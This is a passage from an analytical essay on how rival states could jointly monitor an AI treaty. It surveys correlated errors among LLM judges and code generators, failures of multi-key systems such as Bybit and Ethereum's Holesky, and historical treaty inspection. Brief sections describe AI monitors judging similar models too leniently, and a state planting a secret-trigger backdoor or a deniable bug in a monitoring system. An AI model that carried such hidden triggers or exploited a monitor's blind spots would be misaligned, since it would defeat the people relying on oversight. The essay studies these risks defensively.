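In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks by having 12 models, made by American, Chinese and French companies, write programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the improvement expected from independence. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

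Even the most reliable pair of models did slightly worse than the best single model. This matters less to rival states than to an engineer. An engineer can use the best program, but neither state would accept the other's, however good it was. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is more worrying for a treaty, because disputes over a cap on training would mostly concern runs close to the cap.

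### AI models as judges

A monitoring system might also use an AI model to judge evidence, such as whether a customer's request has a forbidden purpose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' mistakes on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four possible answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers. Two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

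Models from the same company were more alike, but so were accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is mistaken, for example, accurate models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. The 60 per cent figure also doesn't show how often two models are wrong together, which is what a k-of-n rule depends on.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for how accurate the models are. It compares the observed agreement between two models, c_obs, with the agreement expected by chance, c_exp:

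κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. In this case κ equals the correlation ρ used earlier. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

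Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. On two sets of difficult questions, the models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands. In another test, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If A's monitor resembled B's models, it might judge their work too leniently.

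Better models may not always be more alike. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models wrote programs whose failures overlapped less with those of other models. The trend may differ between answering questions and writing code, but the experiments also measured overlap differently.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel gains from having more models. Nine models from seven developers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ are worth

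n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For nine judges this comes to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many similar models joined the panel, it would never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and were wrong on 9 per cent of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors overlap more. However, many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" were reasonable readings that most people did not share.

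How much the systems' errors overlap varies greatly with the task. Kohli found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of a Claude model, from Anthropic, and a Gemini model, from Google. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's scores on 62 tasks correlated at only 0.12, while those of another group of models correlated at about 0.90. Two states would therefore have to measure the overlap on the evidence their systems would judge.

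### Why rivals' systems may make the same mistakes

One possible reason separately built systems fail together is that developers train their models on much of the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a test in which four families of language models answered questions about 300 writing systems. The models came from different companies and had different designs, but their answers were wrong in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. Much of their training text came from the web. This is a plausible explanation for the shared errors, but it is unproven because nobody trained a similar model on different text for comparison.

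A model trained on another model's outputs is also likely to pick up some of its mistakes. If the American accusations of distillation are right, some Chinese models were trained partly on the outputs of American ones. Developers may also do this unintentionally, because text written by AI now circulates on the web, where any of them may collect it.

Different training wouldn't protect the states from a flaw in the treaty, because both teams would work from the same text. The missile-defence specification, which Knight and Leveson had carefully revised after an earlier experiment, was still ambiguous about how to compare certain angles. Decades later, that ambiguity caused some of the AI-written programs to fail. Both systems might also rely on the same sensors. These experiments didn't test that risk, because every program received the same correct input.

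American and Chinese models are not obviously more independent of each other than models from the same country. In Kohli's panel, the errors of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, were among the most correlated with those of the other models, and removing it made the panel slightly more independent. The two models whose programs overlapped least in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment were both American. However, neither study grouped its results by country. A direct test would compare pairs of American models, pairs of Chinese models and mixed pairs on the kind of evidence that a monitoring system would judge. This would be fairly cheap, since many of the models are publicly available.

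### Where rivals' models may disagree too much

The mistakes described so far are errors of fact or reasoning, on questions that have a correct answer. A monitoring system may also have to make political judgements. Suppose an agreement forbids AI training for military customers. The number of chips a customer used is a matter of fact, but whether a university laboratory with some defence funding counts as a military customer is partly political. Each state's developers might train their model to follow their own government's view. The danger on such questions is that the two systems will almost never agree, rather than make the same mistake.

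Very few studies have measured whether separately built systems fail together. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) examined how AI models describe peoples who live on both sides of a border, such as the Lahu and the Jingpo (Kachin) of China and its neighbours. One type of error, which it calls political substitution, appeared only in Chinese models. In the main test it occurred in a DeepSeek model. In a second test with three other models, it occurred nine times in Alibaba's Qwen and never in Claude or Gemini.

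Nine cases are too few to show how often the two countries' models would disagree about a treaty, and describing a people is a different task from deciding whether someone has broken an agreement. But the pattern appeared in models from two separate Chinese companies, so it is unlikely to be one developer's accident. All three models in the second test also distorted people's identities more when questioned in Chinese than in English. So two systems might disagree partly because one read the treaty in English and the other in Chinese.

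Even a small share of political cases could cause many deadlocks. In the earlier example, two honest systems with independent errors disagreed on 406 of 10,000 runs. If 3 per cent of the runs depended on a political question and the systems always disagreed on those, the number of disagreements would rise to about 694.

The states could limit the damage by requiring their systems to agree only on facts, such as who used the chips and for how long, and leaving diplomats to decide whether the customer was military. Before signing, the states could also run both systems on invented cases. If the systems disagreed on a whole class of cases, the negotiators would know which definition needed more work.

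### Rare failures and deliberate ones

Testing can't establish independence when failures have to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this argument about life-critical software. By the 3/n rule, confirming that two systems both wrongly flag fewer than one in a million honest runs would take three million honest test runs without a joint false alarm. Simulation could supply the runs, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulation resembled real data centres.

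The people and AI systems in these experiments also had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson's students were trying to write programs that worked, while a state that builds a monitoring system has a stake in what the system reports. The measured correlations therefore apply to honest mistakes, and can't be used to predict how often two systems would fail together if one builder wanted its system to miss violations.

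The tests would also be poor at finding planted faults. A million random inputs can reveal a fault that affects one input in 10,000, but they have only about a one in 18 trillion chance of triggering a backdoor that opens when an input contains a secret 64-bit pattern.

Instead of adding a backdoor, a state could deliberately include a mistake that honest programmers often make, such as forgetting one of the two angles at which three points lie in a line. If its rival found the mistake, the state could point out that several of Knight and Leveson's students had made the same one.

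## What happened in deployed systems that need several keys or programs

Nobody lost anything when the students' programs failed together, but deployed systems that need several keys or programs hold money, count votes and control nuclear weapons. For a few that failed, enough information is public for outsiders to learn why.

### A lost key and a void election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the leading academic society for the study of codes and ciphers, elects its officers with Helios, an online system that encrypts every ballot. In 2025 three trustees each held a share of the decryption key, and decrypting the result required all three, so no two trustees could conspire to read individual votes or decide the outcome.

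Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their shares, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key, as Turner reported in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Nobody could read the result, so the association voided the election. It had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than losing access to the result, according to heise online's *WTF*.

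The association scheduled a new vote for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association promised clearer written procedures. It also changed the rule to require only two of the three trustees' keys, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025). Readers of Schneier's post pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the old rule had prevented. One reader suggested requiring any three of five trustees.

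If each trustee had a 2 per cent chance of losing a key, the old 3-of-3 rule would ruin about 5.9 per cent of elections, the 2-of-3 rule about 0.12 per cent, and a 3-of-5 rule less than 0.01 per cent. The 3-of-5 rule would still require three people to collude, although there would be ten possible groups of three instead of one.

Two rival states would struggle to find extra trustees they both trusted, but each could split its own key among its own officials. If any two of three American officials could supply the American key, and any two of three Chinese officials the Chinese key, losing one share would not make either key unusable, and each state would keep its veto.

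That would protect the states only from accidents. A government that wanted a deadlock could order all its officials to withhold their shares or say they had lost them. The cryptologists had no reason to doubt that Yung had made an honest mistake, but a rival state would have plenty of reason to suspect a lie and no good way to check.

### Several signatures and one screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept some of its reserves in a wallet that released money only after several people had signed. On 21 February 2025 thieves used a transaction with genuine signatures to empty the wallet of about $1.5 billion. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft in history, according to Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025).

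Bybit's signers thought they were moving funds from a storage wallet to one the exchange used more often. They reviewed the transfer in a web interface supplied by another company, Safe. The attackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to insert code aimed at the signers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

The altered interface worked normally until Bybit was about to make a transaction. NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that the interface then showed the signers a routine transfer while they approved a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Sikder (2025) reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft.

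The attackers got past Bybit's requirement for several keys without stealing any of them. The security firm Sygnia investigated and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, according to the news site DL News. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits had guessed instead that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices.

More signers would have helped little, because they would all have used the same interface. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting any one signer, independently of the rest, and a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the interface. With three signers, the chance of corrupting all of them is 0.05³, or about 0.01 per cent, so the total risk is about 1.01 per cent. A fourth signer reduces the total to just over 1 per cent, and no number of signers can bring it below 1 per cent.

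Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its passwords and other credentials. That closed the attackers' route, but signers who all rely on one interface still share a weak point. It would be safer if each signer used a separate machine, with software from a different supplier, to work out what a transaction will do before signing it. In Cankaya's sealed room, each state's machine similarly hashes the traffic for itself. Officials in Washington and Beijing would repeat Bybit's mistake if they decided whether to contribute their keys by reading the same summary on the same screen.

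Security researchers soon linked the theft to Lazarus, a hacking group sponsored by North Korea. So the theft is also an example of state-backed attackers looking for the easiest way around a multi-key rule and finding it at a supplier.

### How Ethereum's programs vote

Ethereum, the network behind the second-largest cryptocurrency, uses separately written programs on a much larger scale than any experiment. Its computers all keep the same record of transactions and try to add a new batch, called a block, every 12 seconds. Operators called validators put down a deposit, or stake, for the right to vote on which blocks are valid. They vote once per epoch, a period of 32 block slots that lasts 6.4 minutes.

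When validators holding two thirds of the stake support a checkpoint in the record, it becomes "justified". If the next epoch's checkpoint also gets the support of two thirds of the stake, the first checkpoint normally becomes final, and nobody can reverse it without destroying a large part of the stake.

A validator needs an execution client, which checks transactions, and a consensus client, which handles voting. Several teams write competing versions of each to a common specification. As in N-version programming, this is meant to keep the same fault from appearing in every version. Each operator chooses which versions to run, so a program's influence depends on how widely it is used.

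Suppose one program controls a share s of the stake.

- If s is below one third, the program can crash or approve an invalid block, and the rest of the network can still finalise valid ones.
- If s is between one third and two thirds, either fault can stop finalisation, but the program can't finalise an invalid block alone.
- If s is above two thirds, the program can finalise an invalid block.

For two rival states with half the votes each, the two-thirds rule would be a unanimity rule.

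Ethereum also has a way out of deadlock. If more than four epochs pass without finalisation, the network starts to fine validators that aren't voting, and the fines grow quickly, as Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*. The absent validators' stake shrinks until those still voting hold two thirds of what is left. If states A and B each held half the stake and B stopped voting, A would reach two thirds once B had lost half its stake.

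This is an attractive default for rivals, because a silent state keeps its veto for a while but is penalised for using it and eventually loses it. A serious flaw is that if someone cut the connection between the two states, each would see the other as absent and could eventually finalise its own version of events.

### The same wrong setting in three programs

Ethereum's developers rehearse upgrades on test networks, where the currency is worthless. On 24 February 2025 they activated the Pectra upgrade on Holesky, the largest test network. After the upgrade, execution clients needed the address of the contract that receives validators' deposits. This address differs between networks, and three of the five teams that develop execution clients had set it wrongly, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025).

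Three programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address. Each used either the main network's address or, if it had no setting for Holesky, a string of zeros (Beiko and Havel, 2025, *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem*). Despite this difference, all three accepted the same invalid block, which the other two programs, Erigon and Reth, rejected. Knight and Leveson had warned that counting identical faults would miss joint failures of this kind.

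Most validators used the three faulty programs. According to ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective*, 65 per cent of the stake had voted for the invalid chain of blocks within 50 minutes of the upgrade, and this later rose to 71 per cent, enough to justify that chain. ChainSafe develops a consensus client called Lodestar, and had paired all its own Holesky validators with Geth.

Luck and quick action kept the invalid chain from becoming final. ChainSafe thinks an unrelated bug may have helped by keeping validators with 5 to 6 per cent of the stake offline. Michael Sproul, who works on the consensus client Lighthouse, shut down its validators early so that they would not vote for the invalid chain. ChainSafe shut down its own validators about an hour and a half after the upgrade.

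The developers quickly corrected the address, but getting the validators to agree again took two weeks. At first only about 10 per cent of the stake was on the valid chain. Ethereum punishes validators that cast certain contradictory votes, because a dishonest validator could otherwise support two versions of the record. Honest validators that had backed the invalid chain risked the same punishment if they switched. Consensus clients catching up with the network made recovery harder, because they followed the chain with the most votes without first checking its transactions.

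Developers tried to get operators to switch chains together on 28 February, with the safeguards against contradictory votes turned off, but too few did. Participation later rose to 53 per cent, well short of the 66 per cent needed, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum devs push to save Holesky testnet*. The network finalised again on 10 March. By then so many validators were waiting to leave that clearing the queue would take about a year, and the developers launched a replacement network, as Beiko (2025) announced in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates*.

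In response, the execution teams began adding a standard way to retrieve and check each program's settings, so that incompatible settings would cause an error early. ChainSafe planned to split its validators equally among all five execution clients. On the developers' call that Galaxy summarised, one participant doubted that the same rescue could ever work on the main network, where owners would not agree to lose their deposits.

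Rivals' monitoring systems would also depend on settings, such as the size of a cap, the rated speed of each chip and the list of approved models. Two states could write entirely different programs and still load the same wrong settings into both. Comparing the settings before switching the systems on would take little effort, but it would miss any error the two systems shared, so somebody would also have to check the settings against the treaty.

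### A fault that stayed in one program

The main network had a much milder failure on 4 December 2025, just after another upgrade. Some validators that had fallen out of step were sending votes that referred to an old block. To check these votes, the consensus client Prysm reconstructed the state of the network at the time of that block. Some computers attempted this more than 700 times at once and ran out of resources, according to *Mainnet postmortems* by Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm.

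Participation fell from about 97 per cent to 77 per cent, a drop that roughly matched Prysm's share of the network, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Post Fusaka issues summary*. Offchain Labs puts the lowest point at 75 per cent. Over four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 slots had no block. But validators holding more than two thirds of the stake were still voting, so the network kept finalising blocks and most users noticed nothing.

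Less than two hours after the trouble began, Prysm's developers told operators how to switch on an alternative method that the program already contained but left off by default. Participation was back above 95 per cent within another three hours, and later versions of the program fixed the fault.

Client diversity had been less effective in May 2023, when old votes overloaded both Prysm and another consensus client, Teku. Participation fell to 40 per cent one day, and finalisation stopped for about 25 minutes. The next day participation fell to about 31 per cent, and finalisation stopped for about an hour. The network recovered without anyone intervening.

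Lighthouse kept working because its developers had chosen to discard the old votes, while Prysm checked them in case the network had split and the votes belonged to the correct side. Offchain Labs concluded that Lighthouse's choice was better on that occasion, but could have caused trouble if the network really had split. Developers can't know in advance which approach will work better in the next emergency.

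Offchain Labs reported that, as a result of the December fault, Lighthouse might be running on more than 56 per cent of the network by 12 December. It was sensible for each operator to switch to the program that had just performed best, but this left the network more exposed to a fault in Lighthouse. Two states could end up in a similar position if one of them had an embarrassing failure and then copied the method that had worked for the other.

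### Missiles that needed two governments

The nearest precedent for giving two governments a key each is the Thor missile arrangement between the United States and Britain. In 1958 they agreed to station 60 of the American missiles in eastern England, and the missiles stayed there until 1963. The Royal Air Force operated them, while the Americans kept custody of the nuclear warheads. The two governments had to decide jointly to launch.

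A British officer held the physical key that started the launch sequence, and an American officer held the one that armed the warhead. Neither country could fire an armed nuclear missile alone unless it seized the other's key or bypassed the lock.

Under this 2-of-2 rule, the Thor missiles would have been useless if the governments had disagreed in a crisis or if one key had been missing. Both governments could accept this risk because each also had bombers armed with its own nuclear weapons. A unanimity rule is easier to accept when each party has another way to protect itself in a deadlock. In an AI agreement, that protection might be a right to withdraw.

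No Thor missile was ever fired in combat. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, crews brought nearly all of them to readiness but did not have to use the keys. This record provides little evidence of how well dual control settles disputes, because the two governments never had to decide whether to fire.

Britain had no key of its own for the American cruise missiles stationed there in the 1980s. Margaret Thatcher's government said it could have had one by buying the missiles, but preferred to rely on the existing understanding that any use of them would be a joint decision. That kind of promise was enough for a close ally, but it would not be enough between the United States and China.

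### Launch centres that vote

The United States needed a launch rule for its Minuteman missiles that could stop a rogue crew but would still work after a nuclear attack had killed most of the crews. A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch centres, each with two officers on duty. Both officers must turn their keys at the same time to cast their centre's vote to launch, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

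Votes from two centres launch the missiles immediately. A single vote starts a timer, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre first sends a command that holds the launch back.

In peacetime, a rogue crew would therefore have to get past four other centres. If an attack left only one centre working, no other centre could object, and the remaining one could still carry out an order. The timer lets the system distinguish a centre that disagrees from one that no longer exists, which a simple 2-of-5 rule can't do.

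The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal also left time for objections, but a single objector couldn't stop it. If two rivals copied the Minuteman rule exactly, an accused state could regain its veto by objecting every time. They could instead let each objection delay a penalty by, say, a month, up to a fixed limit. The delay would give the accused state time to expose a false alarm or restore contact lost in an accident, but the state couldn't put off a justified penalty indefinitely.

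People who dislike a lock may also weaken it. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, later said that Strategic Air Command had set the codes that unlocked the missiles to eight zeros because it worried more about failing to launch than about an unauthorised launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the people in charge of the lock kept it from restricting them for years.

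### Comparing the failures by cause

The four failures had different causes, and a stricter voting rule would have helped with only one of them.

| Case | Rule | Cause | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptologists' election, 2025 | 3-of-3 | One trustee lost a key | Permanent deadlock and a new election | 2-of-3 rule |
| Bybit, February 2025 | Several signatures | All the signers relied on one altered interface | Theft of about $1.5 billion | Supplier rebuilt its systems |
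| Holesky, February 2025 | Two thirds of stake | Three programs had a wrong address | Invalid chain justified, then two weeks of deadlock | Checks on settings |
| Prysm, December 2025 | Two thirds of stake | One program became overloaded | Missed blocks, but no loss of finality | Changed setting, then a new version |

Requiring more keys would have made the cryptologists' problem worse and would not have protected Bybit. On Ethereum, a threshold of three quarters would have prevented the invalid chain on Holesky from being justified with 71 per cent support. But the same threshold would have brought the main network very close to a halt in December, when participation fell to about 75 per cent. This is the trade-off between false alarms and misses, and one threshold had to cover both incidents.

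Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, which are well known because something went wrong. Most elections and multi-signature payments go through without publicity. By contrast, secrecy may hide some of the missile systems' failures.

### How much would carry over to rivals

Almost everyone who held a key in these cases wanted the system to work. The cryptologists wanted a valid result, and Ethereum's operators spent two weeks getting Holesky running again even though its currency was worthless. When some Holesky operators shut down their validators, the others understood that they were trying to stop an error. A state could shut down its monitoring system to block a true finding and claim that it was stopping an error.

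The causes of these failures apply to rival states more than the recoveries do. Officials in rival states can lose keys, load the wrong settings or trust a corrupted screen as easily as anyone else, and they would face more determined attackers than most companies do. But Ethereum's recoveries depended on people sharing diagnoses in open chat channels and installing new software or changing settings at short notice. During a dispute, state A would be foolish to install an urgent patch from state B without a long inspection, because an emergency would be an ideal time for B to insert a backdoor.

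The states would therefore have to agree on emergency procedures in advance, including who may change the software and what happens to enforcement in the meantime. They could also practise on a test network with invented violations. After Holesky, Beiko and Havel recommended making long periods without finality a standard part of testing, because the consensus clients had never been through one like Holesky's. For two rivals, the equivalent would be a rehearsal in which one side's system stops responding for weeks and that side refuses to explain why.

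## What happened in treaties policed by the rivals themselves

People who monitor a treaty sometimes work for a government that would prefer them to find nothing, whereas Ethereum's operators wanted their network to recover. Rival states have faced this problem since at least 1953 and have tried two main arrangements. In one, the rivals appoint the members of a single body, which can act only if both sides' appointees agree. In the other, each side keeps its own monitors and draws its own conclusions.

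### Four neutral countries in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 barred both sides from building up their forces. The UN Command, led by the United States, and its opponents, North Korea and China, could only replace soldiers one for one and worn-out weapons with others of the same type. They set up the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, and its opponents nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. A country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea.

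The *Armistice Agreement* applied this balance at every level. Each inspection team had at least four officers, half from each pair of countries, and even a two-person sub-team had one from each. The Commission could act only when equal numbers from the two pairs were present. A team was supposed to report as a whole, and a single member's report counted as "information only". The findings went to a second body, the Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman. This second body could not take final action on a team's report until the four countries had evaluated it.

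The senior officer of either side could request an inspection wherever a violation had allegedly occurred, and could call on up to half of the mobile teams. But a team could leave only after the Commission had voted to send it, as Sweden's representative explained in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 738th Meeting* (1954). The votes were often tied two to two, and a tie meant no inspection. For many months nobody inspected the territory between the official ports of entry, particularly in the North.

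In October 1953 the UN Command obtained an inspection of an airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border. According to Jonsson's *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (2006), it had intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters in containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members first refused to send a team and then delayed it. When the team arrived, it found no such containers. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's flight log to find out whether the fighters there had arrived before or after the armistice, but the base commander refused to show it. The Czechoslovak members proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedish and Swiss members would not sign that, so the Commission reported nothing.

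In August 1953 North Korea and China asked for an inspection of three prison camps in the South, and the four countries could not agree on what the team found there either.

A sister commission, which dealt with prisoners of war, had the same four members plus India as chairman. With five members it could not tie, so it was able to make decisions, and it finished its work early in 1954. But its members still disagreed, and the United Nations' *Interim Report of the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission* came with a separate report by the Swedish and Swiss members.

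### How the Korean inspections ended

The inspection teams saw so little that a better voting rule would not have saved the inspections. The armistice allowed permanent teams at five ports of entry on each side. In the North, three of the five were inactive, and four railways crossed from China at places where the agreement allowed no permanent team. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, thought effective control would require about a hundred sites on each side.

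Even at the active ports, the inspectors saw mainly what their hosts had prepared. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, they had to give two hours' notice of a check and could not see original documents. They checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched North Korea's declarations exactly. Two rival monitoring systems would have the same problem if the state they were checking could choose what crossed the cable.

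The North and its two nominees obstructed inspections, and most accounts blame them, but from April 1954 the UN Command imposed similar restrictions in the South. By 1956 the South had the most serious restrictions, according to *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real, 2023), the final report of the Swiss delegation's head, which stayed in the archives for decades. The UN Command even wanted inspectors to look at some ports from a helicopter instead of on the ground. The Poles and Czechoslovaks hardly ever complained about these restrictions, and Real thought they wanted to preserve the Commission no matter what.

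American commanders wanted to be rid of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. In *Abolition of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* (1954), the Joint Chiefs of Staff passed on a complaint that its Polish and Czechoslovak members were exploiting their right to inspect. That November, Dulles (1954) described in *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic Offices* an American plan to suggest that Sweden and Switzerland pull their inspectors back to the demilitarised zone. This would stop all inspections, because the teams could not work without equal numbers from both pairs of countries. Sweden and Switzerland also found the Commission ineffective, but they refused to leave on American terms.

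On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending the Commission's activities in the South. It complained that North Korea had filed 162 reports on incoming weapons, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the UN Command had filed 1,969. The suspension took effect on 9 June, with about four hours' notice to the Commission, and the teams withdrew from both North and South. A year later the UN Command also stopped observing the limit on new weapons. Both steps violated the terms of the armistice, which allowed changes only by mutual agreement.

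The Commission did some good. *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea* (Smith, 1954) reports that American diplomats told the Swedes and the Swiss that their presence in North Korea deterred worse violations. The diplomats had a reason to flatter them, since both countries were threatening to leave. But a longer version of *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* reports that a Swedish inspector who served at a northern port also thought the inspectors' presence calmed both sides, although he called their supervision little more than a symbolic gesture.

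### Khrushchev's three-member council

Five years later the Soviet Union proposed a similar rule for a much more important agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were in Geneva negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and had agreed that one impartial administrator would run the inspections. On 21 March 1961 the Soviet negotiator withdrew Soviet support for a single administrator and proposed a council of three, with one member from the Soviet Union, one from the West and one from the uncommitted countries. The council could act only if all three agreed.

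Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had lost faith in neutral officials. A UN force had gone to the Congo in 1960 under Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's Swedish secretary-general, and Khrushchev believed that Hammarskjöld had used it to serve the West. He wanted three people to share the secretary-general's job as well. In April 1961 he told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. He logically concluded that a state was safe only when its own representative could block a decision. The Crypto AG affair would later justify the same suspicion in another field.

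The United States objected that a state with a veto over its own inspection is not being inspected. In a memorandum in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1961), John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, wrote that the council nullified independent verification. He also objected to other Soviet demands he considered "tantamount to self-inspection". McCloy feared that the idea would spread to every later disarmament agreement and to the United Nations.

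In the House of Commons that July, Frank Allaun suggested letting any two of the three council members decide, which would have removed both rivals' vetoes. Joseph Godber, replying for the government, rejected the modified plan too, according to Hansard (1961). He wanted impartial international servants to carry out the treaty rather than representatives of rival political interests. A new voting rule could not resolve this disagreement, because the British government insisted on impartial officials and Khrushchev believed there were none.

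The negotiators made more progress by giving up on joint control. In 1962 eight non-aligned countries proposed relying on national observation posts instead of an international network. The Soviet representative told the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee that the Soviet Union accepted this proposal as a basis for talks, but the Western powers still wanted the international network.

The remaining gap was underground tests, which seismometers could not always distinguish from earthquakes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, because every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which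 each side could monitor with its own instruments. Separate monitoring made this agreement possible, but only because the treaty excluded underground tests.

### Whether appointees follow the side that named them

Investment arbitration offers some evidence on Khrushchev's claim about neutral men. When a foreign investor sues a government, three arbitrators usually decide the case. The investor names one, the government names another, and a third presides. Unlike the Korean Commission, the panel can decide by majority.

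In 2009 the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg surveyed about 150 published decisions and found 34 in which an arbitrator appointed by one of the parties wrote a separate opinion. In all 34, the losing side had appointed that arbitrator. If the winner's appointee had been equally likely to disagree, the chance of this result would be about one in 17 billion. In *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, van den Berg (2015) suspected that arbitrators had come to feel obliged to dissent when their side lost.

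Brower and Rosenberg, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, replied that 78 per cent of the cases produced no dissent. Lawyers study arbitrators' views before choosing one, so a dissenter may simply share the outlook of the party that chose them, without any bad faith. Van den Berg answered that a shared outlook might explain many of the dissents, but hardly all.

A larger dataset makes the pattern look less extreme. Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, examined all the known arbitrators up to 2022 and looked at the first dissent by each. Arbitrators whom investors had named favoured investors in 70 per cent of these dissents, and those whom governments had named favoured governments in 76 per cent. The difference from van den Berg's result may come from the sample or from how the researchers classified the opinions. After a first dissent, arbitrators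 were more likely to get further work as one party's appointee and less likely to get work as the presiding arbitrator. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if dissents advertised loyalty. (Charles Brower, who defended the practice, had written ten dissents, the most of anyone in the data.)

In survey experiments with arbitration experts, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) found that professional arbitrators tend to favour the side that appointed them (*Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*). They used experiments because parties choose people who already lean their way, so past cases can't show whether the appointment itself changes anyone's judgement. *Reconceptualizing the party-appointed arbitrator and the meaning of impartiality* (2023) dismisses most empirical claims in this debate as deeply flawed.

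For rival states, the unanimous cases may matter more than the dissents. Peinhardt and Miller found that 86 per cent of cases ended without a dissent, so appointees regularly sign decisions against the party that named them. But arbitrators are private professionals who need a good reputation among their colleagues, while the Polish officers in Korea answered to a government. An arbitrator who refuses to sign also knows that the other two arbitrators can outvote him or her. If one appointee could block the decision, as under a unanimity rule, a refusal would help the losing party much more.

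### Watching from outside

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote separate monitoring into two arms control agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement from the same SALT talks froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Under both agreements, each side would check the other without inspectors, using its national technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts.

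To protect this arrangement, each side promised in both agreements not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The United States had therefore promised by 1972 not to obstruct the kind of Soviet satellite that had been spying on places like Nebraska a year earlier.

The negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. SALT counted silos and submarines, which are large and slow to build, and did not count missiles in warehouses or the warheads under a missile's nose cone. An AI treaty that relied on satellites would have to limit things like the number and size of data centres.

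A photograph can still be ambiguous, so the two countries created a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss what they had seen. It met in private, usually in Geneva. It could not vote, convict or punish, and neither government had to accept the other's explanation.

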